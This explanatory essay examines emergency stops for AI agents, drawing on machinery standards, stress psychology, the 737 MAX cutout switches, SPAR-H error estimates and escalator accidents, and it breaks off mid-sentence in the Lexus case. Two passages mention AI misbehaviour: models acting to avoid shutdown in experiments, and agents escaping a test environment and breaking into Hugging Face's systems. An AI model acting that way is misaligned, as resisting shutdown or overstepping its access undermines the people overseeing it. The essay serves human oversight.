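# Emergency stops for AI systems: finding the control, using it and rehearsing

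## What an emergency stop is and the steps it takes

An emergency stop is a control, or a short set of actions, that halts a running system to prevent or limit harm, overriding its normal operation. The red button beside an escalator is an everyday example. Factories, railways, chemical plants and nuclear reactors have emergency stops too. Companies now let AI systems run code, send messages and change records without a person approving each step, and people need a way to stop those systems as well.

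To stop an AI system in an emergency, a person has to notice that something is wrong, decide to stop the system, find the control, operate it, and confirm that the system has halted. The button is used only in the fourth step, and a failure at any of the five can leave the system running. A practical question for any AI system in use is therefore what has to be true for a person to complete all five steps in time.

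### The definition that machine builders use

Engineers developed most of the vocabulary of emergency stops for machinery. The main standard is ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), from the International Organization for Standardization. It applies to all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. It defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action sets off, intended to avert or reduce a hazard to people, the machine or the work in progress.

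Most of the detailed requirements make things easier for the person pressing the button. The stop must be available at all times and must override every other function in every operating mode, without disabling protective functions such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. After someone presses the button, the machine must stay stopped until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not restart the machine. Kollmorgen, which makes motors and drives, adds in its guidance that users must understand immediately how to work the control, without consulting instructions. ISO also has rules on placing and marking the buttons, which affect how quickly people find them.

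ISO requires designers to build the stop so that a person deciding whether to press it does not have to consider what will happen next. The designer must consider that beforehand, because a bystander in an emergency does not have time to.

By default, one button stops the whole machine. ISO allows a button to stop only part of it where, for instance, halting all the linked machinery at once would create new dangers, but it must be clear to anyone at the button which part it stops. The emergency stop is a backup for when guards and other safeguards are not enough, and it never replaces them.

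### Cutting the power or winding down

Pressing the button settles that the machine will stop. It leaves open how. For that, engineers turn to a companion standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021), or IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines too large to carry by hand while they work. It distinguishes three stop categories, and Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page from a robot maker's manual, states them compactly:

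- Category 0 removes power immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to rest in a controlled way and removes power once it has stopped.
- Category 2 brings the machine to rest in a controlled way and leaves the power on.

Categories 0 and 1 can both serve in an emergency, and the designer chooses between them by assessing the machine's risks. According to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry by the sensor maker wenglor, category 2 is unsuitable for emergencies and is reserved for changes of operating mode. It is used a little more widely in practice, though. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes robots that come to a category 2 standstill whenever sensors detect a worker nearby and restart automatically once the worker leaves. Because the power stays on, the machine can restart quickly, which is convenient on a production line but undesirable when the machine has just injured someone.

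Category 1 exists because machines sometimes need power to stay safe. A magnetic chuck, for example, uses current to grip a metal workpiece, which can fly off if the current fails while it is spinning. ISO therefore notes that equipment such as magnetic chucks and brakes may have to keep running through an emergency stop, and that some machines need a fixed shutdown sequence.

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) contrasts escalators with chemical plants. Anyone may stop an escalator, and doing so is generally safe. In a chemical plant, the running process itself keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so an abrupt halt can cause the very gas release that the operators were trying to prevent. Trained staff instead shut the plant down in a set order, with automatic shutdown systems, relief valves and physical containment as backup in case a step fails. Many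 plants also have equipment that moves toward a safe state by itself when it loses power or a control signal.

The goal of an emergency stop is a safe state, a condition in which the stopped system does no further harm. This may differ from having no power. A nuclear reactor whose chain reaction has stopped still produces heat and needs cooling, so switching everything off would be a disaster. An abrupt emergency stop on an escalator can make riders fall, and for ordinary halts Washington's transit authority used a "glide stop" that brought the steps to rest gently within 60 inches. A false stop, meaning one ordered when nothing was wrong, can therefore hurt people too.

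### What is different about an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. For example, an agent with access to a full disk can delete files itself, whereas a chatbot would only describe which ones to delete.

The model at the centre of an agent only produces output, which can include requests to send an email or run a command. The harness, the ordinary software that runs the agent, reads these requests and carries them out. Perez emphasises that no email is sent until the program that holds the email account acts on the request. To use the account, that program needs a credential, which is a password or digital key that lets a program use an account or service. If someone revokes the credential, the program loses its access, whatever the model outputs.

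An agent's harness is conventional software, so people can stop it with conventional measures such as revoking the credential, closing the account or cutting the connection. Some models have acted to avoid shutdown in controlled experiments, which is another reason to put the stop where the model's output can't alter it.

The harness is often several programs. One drives the model, others connect it to its tools, and the services those tools use may belong to other companies. People can halt an agent at any of these layers, but each has its own control and often its own owner, and halting one may leave activity running at another. An emergency stop for an AI system may therefore require a short set of actions, whereas ISO asks for a single one.

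Closing the model's session stops its requests but not the work the agent has already started. Suppose that an hour before an employee closes the session, the agent scheduled a job for two in the morning and sent a payment company instructions for a batch of refunds. Both can go ahead without the model. Perez compares this to the chemical plant, and says a clean stop has to close each scheduled task and sent instruction in turn. A halt also doesn't undo anything. Files that the agent deleted stay deleted until somebody restores them from a backup, if there is one.

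A sudden halt can also do damage. An agent stopped halfway through moving customer records from one database to another may leave some customers in both and others in neither. Engineers know what a metal press's safe state is before the machine leaves the factory, but an agent's safe state depends on what it was doing when it was stopped. Perez counts the meaning of "safe state" among the hard questions that AI laws have so far left open. This makes ISO's clause about not weighing the consequences difficult to follow. If no designer has worked out what a halt will do, the person at the keyboard has to work it out during the incident.

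### The five steps

Noticing the problem means that a person becomes aware of it, so a warning on a screen that nobody is watching does not count. The person who notices is not always the one with the control. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it at its own end without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

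Deciding to stop means weighing the harm of letting the system run against the harm of stopping it needlessly, often with little evidence and sometimes without clear permission. Finding the control includes getting to it. On a factory floor, that may mean walking a few metres. With an AI agent, it may mean working out which of a dozen administrative pages has the right switch and logging in. Operating the control means pressing a button, sending a command or revoking a credential. A button that lights up shows only that the button works, so confirming the halt means checking that the system itself has stopped.

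Nuclear regulators have long divided emergency work in a similar way. In 2007 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published guidance on what operators must do by hand, outside the main control room, to bring a reactor to a safe condition after a fire. The background was a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant that damaged the cables of both the shutdown equipment and its backups. For every such manual action, the NRC wants an analysis showing that operators have time to diagnose the need for it, travel to the place, perform the action and confirm the plant's response before the harm occurs. Diagnosis covers both noticing and deciding. Travel corresponds to finding the control, and the guidance explicitly says that staff must be able to "find and reach" the equipment as well as work it.

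The NRC lists the tasks that take up the time before anyone touches a valve. People may have to pick out the right procedure, call the right colleague, collect a radio, put on protective gear and walk across the site.

### Counting the time

The time to stop is the time from the first sign of trouble to a confirmed halt, covering all five steps. If a system does damage at a steady rate, the harm is roughly that rate multiplied by the time to stop:

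harm ≈ rate of damage × (noticing + deciding + finding + operating + confirming)

Suppose a company's AI agent begins deleting customer records by mistake, at 200 a minute. One employee deals with it alone, and nine minutes pass between the first deletion and confirmation that the agent has stopped.

| Step | Minutes | Records deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | 1 | 200 |
| Deciding to stop | 1 | 200 |
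| Finding the control | 6 | 1,200 |
| Operating it | 0.5 | 100 |
| Confirming the halt | 0.5 | 100 |
| Total | 9 | 1,800 |

Buying a faster button does little good while the search takes most of the time. A button that worked in half the time would save 15 seconds, or 50 records out of 1,800, and one that worked instantly would save 100. Cutting the search from six minutes to three would save 600 records, a third of the total, and might take only a link in the right place.

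The formula is rough. It assumes that the steps happen one after another, but one person could look for the control while another decides whether to use it. The last row of the table is pessimistic if the control worked, because the deletions then ended after eight and a half minutes and the final hundred records are safe. Until somebody checks, though, the agent may still be deleting records. The rate of damage can also vary. If the agent's errors multiply, the later minutes do more damage than the early ones, and a long search is worse than the table suggests.

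Sometimes there is also a deadline. Suppose the company has only 1,500 records. The agent deletes the last of them after seven and a half minutes, while the employee is still searching for the control, so even a button that worked instantly would save none. If the search takes three minutes, the control takes effect at five and a half minutes and 400 records survive.

The NRC's method is designed for deadlines like this. It compares the time available before the harm with the time the whole task takes, which the plant's staff must support with a timed demonstration. It then calls for extra time, because a demonstration leaves out problems such as a locked door, a stiff valve wheel, smoke or a colleague at the far side of the site. In one exercise, the NRC found that allowing twice the demonstrated time would reasonably cover such uncertainties, though it does not require that figure. By that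 estimate, a company whose staff took nine minutes to halt an agent on a quiet afternoon should plan for eighteen.

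## How pressure impairs the search for a control

In the example of the deleted customer records, the employee spent six of the nine minutes looking for the control. People search worse when they are alarmed, and psychologists have proposed several explanations, some better supported than others. But even calm people often don't know where the control is.

### Recognising a control and recalling where it is

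In *Fire drill*, Castel, Vendetti and Holyoak (2012) asked 54 people in a university psychology building where the fire extinguisher nearest their office was. Only 13 (24%) knew. Participants had occupied their offices for almost five years on average, and the nearest extinguisher was never more than about 25 feet from the door. People who had been there longer did no better. Holyoak had discovered after a safety class that an extinguisher hung inches from the door knob he had been turning for 25 years.

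The researchers then sent people out to look, and 92% found an extinguisher within five seconds of leaving their office. Recognising an object in view is easier than recalling its location from memory. A bright red cylinder in a corridor is easy to recognise, so their poor memories made almost no difference. Poor memory would matter much more if the control were a setting three menus deep, because people can't recognise the control until they reach the right page.

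Two months later the researchers asked 35 of the same people about other objects. Nearly all knew where the drinking fountain was, and 80% knew where the clock was, but only 26% knew where the nearest fire alarm was. Finding it typically took five to ten seconds, longer than finding an extinguisher. The alarms were smaller, and each floor had two alarms and six extinguishers. All 35 still remembered the extinguisher they had gone looking for. The building had held a fire drill a week before the first interviews, but it only required people to leave, so nobody had practised finding alarms or extinguishers.

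Nobody in the study by Castel and colleagues was frightened, and there was no smoke in the corridors. The researchers point out that a person in a real fire might have to rely on memory.

People can use an object regularly without remembering it well. *Attention and Incidental Memory in Everyday Settings* (Castel, Nazarian and Blake, 2015) describes people who misplace the features of a penny, and cites similar research on telephone keypads, keyboards and lift buttons. An engineer who opens an administrative console every day may still be unable to say where its stop switch is.

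### Narrowed attention

The classic account of attention under stress is Easterbrook's 1959 review, *The effect of emotion on cue utilization and the organization of behavior*, which concluded that people use fewer of the cues around them as they become more aroused, meaning more keyed up in body and mind. A moderately aroused person can still attend to many things at once, but at high arousal a few stand out and the rest fade. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation*, a review, gives the example of a crime witness who notices the weapon and the hand holding it at the expense of everything else. Similarly, the employee with the runaway agent might focus on the screen where records are disappearing and miss the stop control on another screen.

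*Expectancy or Salience?* (2023) examined the effects of a narrowed view without inducing stress. Participants watched a bank of moving dials for pointers that crossed a threshold, and some could see only the area they were looking at directly. Those participants could still keep their eyes on pointers already near the threshold, but they had trouble catching fast-moving pointers elsewhere, which people normally notice from the corner of the eye. The experiment imitates only the visual side of narrowing, though, and a stressed person may also overlook things in plain view.

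Psychologists disagree about why attention narrows under pressure. Sørensen and Barratt (2014), in *Is threat the only modulator of attentional selectivity?*, discuss an experiment from which researchers concluded that threat narrows attention but arousal alone does not. They also note that Easterbrook wrote of a drive to withdraw, and that later readers commonly emphasize arousal. *The Role of Epistemic Motivation in the Link between Arousal and Focus*, a 2009 dissertation, reports eight studies and argues that people take arousal as a sign of how urgent a situation is, which need not narrow their attention. *Myths of trauma memory* (2024) finds considerable support for narrowing but warns against oversimplifying it. For instance, a horrific sight may both draw the eye and cause the emotion, in which case people are not staring because of the emotion.

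If attention narrows only under threat, someone in an office watching an error count climb during an AI incident may be less affected than a pilot whose aircraft is diving. Much of the research also concerns what witnesses remember afterwards, which is only indirect evidence about what an operator can find at the time.

### Startle and surprise

Startle is an involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a bang. Surprise is a reaction to events that contradict what a person expected, and it can happen without any noise.

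*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects* collects laboratory work on startle. In one experiment, students and secretaries responded more slowly after a loud pistol shot. Other experiments compared a startling noise with a milder one during a simulated air traffic control task. Researchers have found that startle disrupts simple reactions for one to three seconds and information processing for 30 to 60 seconds.

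Hitting a large button at arm's length is close to a simple reaction, so startle should delay it by only a few seconds. Working out which of several consoles controls an agent requires information processing, which startle could impair for a minute. At 200 deletions a minute, a full minute's delay would mean 200 more records deleted, but the actual loss would be lower because startle slows thinking without halting it.

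*Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which pilots dealt with simulated in-flight events while also responding to sounds. The more severely an event startled a pilot, the slower the pilot responded to the sounds. But when the researchers compared whole scenarios, the more startling ones did not slow pilots significantly more, because differences in workload and manual flying outweighed the effect. Startle therefore seems to be a real but modest handicap.

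News of a misbehaving AI agent is more likely to arrive as a message or a chart than as a loud noise, so the person who reads it will more often be surprised than startled. The figure of 30 to 60 seconds may therefore not apply.

### Falling back on habit

The evidence that people under stress do whatever they have done most often is weaker than the claim's popularity suggests. If they do, someone in an AI incident might close the chat window, which feels like stopping the agent but leaves its scheduled jobs in place.

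Two experiments by the psychologists Schwabe and Wolf, published in 2009 and 2010, are the usual evidence that stress makes people fall back on habit. Participants learned which symbols on a screen brought them chocolate milk and which brought orange juice. They then ate chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full. Someone choosing according to what they wanted should then have picked the symbol for that flavour less often. Participants whom the researchers had stressed kept choosing it, apparently out of habit.

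Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023), in *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, repeated both experiments, with 80 and 95 people. They stressed half the participants by having them hold a hand in ice-cold water while an experimenter watched and criticised them. They did not reproduce the original result. But the unstressed participants also kept choosing the flavour they had just filled up on, so the comparison provides little evidence about stress either way.

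Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025) report a clearer negative result in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*. They put about half of 129 participants through a stressful procedure, such as a mock job interview in front of an impassive jury. All participants then learned, over 784 trials, to press particular keys to win money or avoid losing it. Finally, they had to press keys for a different purpose, and the correct key sometimes conflicted with the one they had learned. The stressed group was no more likely to revert to the learned response, and the sample was large enough that the researchers would almost certainly have detected a medium-sized effect.

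By contrast, *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* (2022) used decoding of brain activity during learning and found that stress weakened the representation of outcomes and strengthened that of responses, which is consistent with a shift towards habit.

All this evidence comes from laboratories, and the habits in Zwosta and colleagues' experiments were only minutes old when tested. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the much older habit of an engineer who has closed the same window thousands of times. An organisation would be unwise to assume that staff under stress will automatically do what they were trained to do.

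### The cutout switches of the Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had a control within reach that could stop MCAS, an automatic function that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS did this by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Two switches on the control stand, labelled STAB TRIM CUTOUT, disconnected the motor that moved the stabiliser. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after a sensor fed MCAS false readings, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed for the same reason. The two accidents killed 346 people.

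The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes three flights on which this happened. The first was a Lion Air flight on an aircraft that crashed on its next flight, with a different crew. After several nose-down movements, the captain set the switches to cutout, which turned off the motor. When he moved them back, the problem returned almost at once, so he set them to cutout again. The crew flew on, adjusting the stabiliser by hand, and landed safely.

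The crew of the next flight never cut the motor off. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. Each time, the pilots tried to counter it with the ordinary trim switches on their control wheels, but they did not fully succeed the last few times.

The Ethiopian crew did find the control. They discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them within a few MCAS activations. This stopped the motor but did not make the aircraft safe, because the stabiliser was already set nose-down and stayed there, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before impact the motor was evidently connected again, because the recorder shows the stabiliser responding to two brief trim commands from the pilots. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

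Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it should not. In its safety assessment, it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the resulting movement, immediately relieve the forces on the controls, and follow memorised procedures. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Boeing therefore rated the hazard "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and that rating determined how strict the system's safety requirements had to be.

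Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating the sensor fault that would cause the movement. The pilots felt the controls grow heavy and saw the trim wheel turn. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and triggered warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The test therefore measured whether pilots could recognise one clear symptom, but the real crews had to pick it out from several alarms. The NTSB compares their situation with the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, in which a succession of failure messages made it harder for the crew to work out that the airspeed probes were blocked.

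The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA:

- Boeing should redo the MAX assessments that assumed an immediate and correct response, this time considering every alert that might accompany the fault, and should change the design, procedures or training where needed.
- Other makers of large aircraft should do the same.
- The FAA should tell foreign regulators about the problem.
- The FAA should develop better methods for testing assumptions about how pilots respond.
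- It should then write those methods into its rules.
- It should set design standards for cockpit systems that point pilots to the most urgent action when several alerts sound at once.
- It should then require such systems on large aircraft.

NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said that the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA assumed they would. He stressed that the report did not analyse the pilots' own actions, so it does not show how much of their difficulty came from startle, narrowed attention, training or the heavy controls. For anyone designing an emergency stop, the report's more useful finding is that nobody had tested the assumed response with all the alarms sounding.

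### Estimating the chance of failure with SPAR-H

The NTSB also cited a 2002 study by the FAA and industry that had found no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular aircraft design. Nuclear engineers do estimate how often a person will fail at a given task under given conditions, and call this the human error probability. *The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* (NUREG/CR-6883, 2005) describes a widely used method, Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis (SPAR-H).

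In the NRC's step-by-step guide to the method, the analyst first classifies the task as diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis covers noticing and deciding, as it does in the NRC's fire guidance, and has a base error rate of 0.01, or one failure in 100 attempts. Action means carrying out the response and has a base error rate of 0.001. Finding the control can be either, since walking to a marked button is action but working out which console stops the agent is closer to diagnosis.

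Next, the analyst rates eight performance-shaping factors, the conditions that make failure more or less likely. Each rating has a multiplier. A nominal rating, meaning ordinary conditions, counts as 1 and changes nothing. The multipliers for a reactor at power have these ranges:

| Factor | Diagnosis | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | 0.01 to 10 | 0.01 to 10 |
| Stress | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
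| Complexity | 0.1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Experience and training | 0.5 to 10 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Procedures | 0.5 to 50 | 1 to 50 |
| Ergonomics, including the interface | 0.5 to 50 | 0.5 to 50 |
| Fitness for duty | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| Work processes | 0.8 to 2 | 0.5 to 5 |

If there isn't enough time to do the task, or the person is unfit to do it, the method sets the probability of failure to 1. Otherwise, the analyst multiplies the base rate by all eight multipliers.

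Suppose someone has already decided to stop an agent and only has to carry out the stop. In one case, a practised operator has a clear, well-placed control. In the other, a novice under extreme stress has a poor interface and an incomplete procedure. All other factors are nominal.

| Factor | Practised operator | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 1 (nominal) | 5 (extreme) |
| Experience and training | 0.5 (high) | 3 (low) |
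| Procedures | 1 (nominal) | 20 (incomplete) |
| Ergonomics | 0.5 (good) | 10 (poor) |
| Other four factors | 1 | 1 |
| Product of the multipliers | 0.25 | 3,000 |

For the practised operator, 0.001 × 0.25 gives 0.00025, or one failure in 4,000 attempts. For the novice, 0.001 × 3,000 gives 3, which is impossible, since no probability can exceed 1. SPAR-H therefore has a correction for cases in which three or more factors are adverse, meaning that their multipliers are above 1:

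human error probability = (base rate × product) ÷ (base rate × (product − 1) + 1)

For the novice this gives 3 ÷ (0.001 × 2,999 + 1), or 3 ÷ 3.999, which is about 0.75, so the novice fails about three times out of four. The correction multiplies the odds of failure by 3,000, rather than the probability. Because odds have no upper limit, the probability stays below 1 however large the multiplier is.

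Changing one rating at a time shows which factors cause the novice's trouble. Each row below sets the named factors to nominal and leaves the others unchanged.

| What improves | Chance that the novice fails |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% |
| Training | 50% |
| Stress | 38% |
| Interface | 23% |
| Procedure | 13% |
| Interface and procedure | 1.5% |

The last row uses plain multiplication because it has only two adverse factors. By this calculation, an organisation that fixes its interface and its procedure can leave a stressed novice in charge and still expect success more than 98 times in 100. Reducing the novice's stress would help far less and be harder to arrange.

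The figures so far leave out diagnosis, which means recognising the problem and choosing the response. If the same people must also do this under the same conditions, the practised operator's chance of failing at it is 0.0025. The novice's multipliers come to 10,000, more than for action, because inexperience has a multiplier of 10 in diagnosis and only 3 in action. The novice's corrected probability of failure is 0.99. SPAR-H adds the probabilities for diagnosis and action, which gives the practised operator a total of 0.00275, or about one failure in 360. The novice's total exceeds 1, so failure is practically certain.

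The guide's next step is to account for dependence, meaning that a person who fails at one task may be more likely to fail at the next. For example, an employee who stops the wrong agent may then check that same agent to confirm the halt.

### How far to trust the numbers

The multipliers are less exact than they look. *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (Boring and Blackman, 2007) says that the method's own documents do not clearly explain where the multipliers came from. It traces most of them to THERP, an older nuclear method that relies partly on expert judgement. The ratings also depend on judgement. One analyst may call an interface poor where another calls it misleading, which changes the multiplier from 10 to 50.

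SPAR-H's numbers are also meant for nuclear plants, where trained crews work with equipment they know well. When engineers adapted the method for the petroleum industry, they proposed changing its factors, rating levels and multipliers. Nobody has calibrated it for people stopping AI agents, so the novice's 75% is an illustration, not a forecast for a company's risk register. The ranking of the remedies is a little more reliable because it depends only on which multipliers are larger, but those multipliers come from the same sources.

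Because SPAR-H multiplies its factors together, extreme stress multiplies the odds or the probability of failure by five whether the control is in plain sight or behind three menus. But Castel and colleagues' findings suggest that stress should do more harm in the second case, where the person has to rely on memory.

IDHEAS-ECA, a newer NRC method, describes how people fail in more detail than SPAR-H. Instead of two kinds of task, it has five functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action, and coordination between teams. For each action, the analyst identifies how thinking could go wrong and which conditions make this more likely, and software calculates the probability of failure. Coordination between teams matters in cases like the Hugging Face break-in, which involved two companies.

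IDHEAS-ECA does not settle how to combine the factors. The NRC has paid the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) to evaluate the technical basis for how the method combines them. A better formula would still not supply the missing data on AI systems. To get its own error rates, a company would have to count how often its staff fail to stop an agent, in drills and in real incidents.

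## What makes a stop control easy to find

In the study by Castel and colleagues, people found fire extinguishers quickly because the extinguishers were in plain view. An emergency stop can be just as visible and still go unused. In two accidents on the same escalator near Boston, people used the stop in one but not in the other.

### Two accidents at Davis station

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The machinery caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Perez writes that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. Two of them pulled at him briefly and moved on. About 12 people walked past before somebody called 911, about 18 minutes after the fall, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back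 in the News Amid Probe* (2026). An employee of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), Boston's transit agency, stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

After the surveillance video became public in mid-May, the MBTA began running an announcement on its station screens. It showed riders where the red stop buttons are and told them to press one and call 911 in an emergency, as the news aggregator Particle's *MBTA Rolls Out Escalator Safety PSAs After Davis Square Death* describes. On 31 July the same escalator caught the clothing of a woman who had fallen backward, and she hurt her hand. The person ahead of her hit the stop button, the Boston television station WHDH (2026) reports, and Perez puts the time at about two minutes.

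The difference between twenty minutes and two may not be due to the campaign. The death had also been in the news for weeks, so the person who pressed the button in July may have learned about it from a newspaper rather than a station screen. That person was also on the same escalator, just ahead of the woman who fell. In February, people came down a parallel staircase and passed a man who was already on the ground, and some may have thought he was drunk or asleep. The hour and the crowd were different too.

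Riders had also used these buttons before there was any campaign. In 2021 an escalator at Boston's Back Bay station suddenly ran backwards and injured nine people. Claire Maia, a visitor from New Orleans, had just stepped off it. She told NECN's *MBTA Investigates Back Bay Escalator Malfunction That Injured 9* that she knew escalators had a stop button, so she looked for it and held it down until the steps stopped. As a visitor, she probably didn't know beforehand where the button was. If she is typical, a campaign needs to teach people only that the button exists and that they are allowed to press it, not where to find each one.

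The City of Cambridge, next to Somerville, reported another success in June 2026, when passers-by stopped an escalator that had trapped someone by loose clothing. Firefighters freed the person unhurt. City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advises riders to note where the buttons are as they approach an escalator. This is sensible, since everyone Castel and colleagues sent to look for an extinguisher still remembered it two months later. But the Cambridge rescue, like the one at Davis, came soon after the same burst of publicity, so it does little to separate the effect of the campaign from that of the news.

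A better test would use more accidents. The MBTA had 177 escalators in 2021, according to CBS News' *MBTA Says Inspectors Checked Escalator 3 Weeks Before It Malfunctioned*. Someone could use video of every entrapment on them to time how long each escalator took to stop, then compare the times before and after the campaign, ideally alongside those from a city that had no campaign. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to think that telling people about the button probably helps, by an unknown amount. That is enough reason to run an announcement on existing screens, since it costs very little.

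### Hidden buttons and unused ones

A person may fail to press a stop button because they can't find it, don't think of it, or don't realise that anyone needs help. A more conspicuous button solves the first problem and perhaps the second, but not the third.

An accident in Seattle in April 2013 shows how these failures can follow one another. A man fell on a station escalator early in the morning, and his clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his neck. Seattle Weekly (2014) reconstructed what happened next from the security video. Two people rode past on the neighbouring escalator, one at 5:22 and one at 5:26, but it is unclear from the video whether they saw him. A third, Andre Roby, arrived at 5:33 and went to help at once. He pulled at the man's arms and clothing, called 911, and found and pressed the stop button at 5:36. By then the man had been struggling to breathe for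 more than 15 minutes, and medics could not revive him.

Roby noticed the emergency and decided to act within seconds, yet the escalator ran for another three minutes. The article does not explain whether he was looking for the button or had not yet thought of it. Pulling at a trapped person is the obvious thing to do, and two people at Davis did the same. Stopping the machine first works better but is less obvious. A "Stop" sign helps someone who is looking for a way to stop the escalator, but a person who is busy pulling may need to have heard beforehand that the button comes first. In its announcement, the MBTA told people to press the button, then call 911.

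The state's investigators listed three contributing circumstances in Seattle, one of which was that two people had passed without giving aid or pressing the emergency stop. The escalator dated from 1987 and lacked a switch, found on newer models, that stops the steps automatically when something jams where they fold away. The state did not require owners to add the switch to old machines, so its findings did not mention that it was missing. The chief inspector told the paper that these switches are not foolproof. But an automatic stop does not depend on who is passing at 5:22 in the morning, and an owner who relies on bystanders should at least know how long they can take to press the button.

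Signs also have limits. In March 2026 Washington's Metro tried to keep luggage off the escalators at Dulles airport with signs and a three-foot bollard directly in front of them. In WTOP's *A new Metro safety measure at Dulles Airport seems invisible to most* (2026), a reporter watched for about 15 minutes and saw almost everyone walk past with their bags. It isn't clear how many failed to notice the signs and how many didn't care. This is weak evidence about emergencies, because a traveller with a suitcase has a reason to ignore the signs that a person looking for a stop button doesn't have. But it is a good reason not to assume that people have taken in the signs around them.

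People whose job includes stopping the escalator seem to do it faster. In May 2026 two riders fell within a week on one escalator at another Washington station, and the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Rhode Island Ave (B04) Escalator Inspection* (2026) gives the timings from video. The station manager shut the escalators down about 57 seconds after the first fall. After the second, a security guard standing at the bottom turned the escalator off within a minute or two. Both already knew that there was a button and that they could use it. They still had to notice the fall, and a station manager told the inspector that the camera feeds are visible only inside the booth, so staff can't see them while walking around the station. An employee also stopped the escalator at Davis, but only after the 911 call had summoned staff.

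### Visibility and misuse

According to Perez, Washington's Metro initially did not publicise its escalators' stop buttons because officials feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. The agency ordered prominent signs in 1989, after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

The officials had reason to fear pranks. A maintenance worker in Los Angeles told his agency's newsletter, LA Metro (2008), that he had watched on the station cameras as children shut down every escalator in a station, which his team then had to restart. Perez reports that one British railway operator recorded 219 deliberate misuses of its passenger alarms in a year, even though misuse is punishable by a fine.

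But hiding the button also hides it from the people who need it. Someone whose friend is choking has only a few minutes to find it, less time than a prankster has. Washington's policy therefore probably delayed rescues more than it deterred pranks, although nobody seems to have measured either effect.

A rough way to think about the choice is to compare two products. Making the button conspicuous is worthwhile if

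extra rescues × harm avoided per rescue > extra false stops × harm per false stop

Suppose, with invented numbers, that prominent signs across a transit system would lead to 200 more false stops a year, and that one false stop in 500 causes a serious injury. The signs would then lead to 0.4 serious injuries a year. If they also saved one life every two years, they would clearly be worth having. If one false stop in 20 caused a serious injury, the signs would lead to ten a year, and the decision would be much harder.

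Washington's original policy tried to reduce the number of false stops. It is often better to reduce the harm each one does, the last term in the formula, because this can be done without hindering the person who needs the button. The gentle "glide stop" that Metro used for ordinary halts reduces that harm, but it takes longer, and the delay matters in an entrapment. Current trains in Britain make a different compromise. A passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver without applying the brakes, and the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform. A prank then does less damage, but in a genuine emergency the passenger has to wait for the driver's decision.

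Visible buttons also let strangers stop the machine, a benefit that the officials in Washington may not have considered. In a fatal accident at the city's Columbia Heights station in 2018, a man in a wheelchair fell backward from near the top of an escalator. The steps were dragging him up again from the bottom when an unidentified customer pressed the stop, according to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (2019). Operators can't station a trained employee at every escalator, but another passenger is often nearby.

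The case for hiding the stop is probably weaker for an AI agent than it was for escalators, though this is an inference from evidence about public places. The people who can see an agent's controls are mostly logged-in staff, so the likely misuse is an accidental click or an honest false alarm. The software can also record who pressed the button, whereas Perez points out that it can be impossible to trace who pressed a button open to everyone. However, a false stop may leave an agent's work half finished, which can be harder to recover from than a stopped escalator. The remedy is again to make the halt less damaging, for instance by having the harness record what was in progress, so that nobody feels a need to hide the button.

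### The Lexus ignition button

Designers can also protect a control from accidental use by making it harder to operate. On 28 August 2009 Mark Saylor, an off-duty California Highway Patrol officer, was driving near San Diego in a Lexus ES 350 that a dealer had lent him. The accelerator stuck, apparently because an ill-fitting floor mat had trapped the pedal, and the car sped out of control. A passenger called 911 and said they had no brakes. The car crashed, killing Saylor, his wife, their daughter and his brother-in-law.

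Switching off the engine would have ended the acceleration. In a car with an ordinary key, the driver does this by turning the key back, whether the car is parked or moving. The Lexus had a button instead. A short press switched off the engine when the car was parked, but the driver had to hold the button for about three seconds when the car was moving. Everyone in the car died, so none of them could report whether Saylor tried to switch off the engine.

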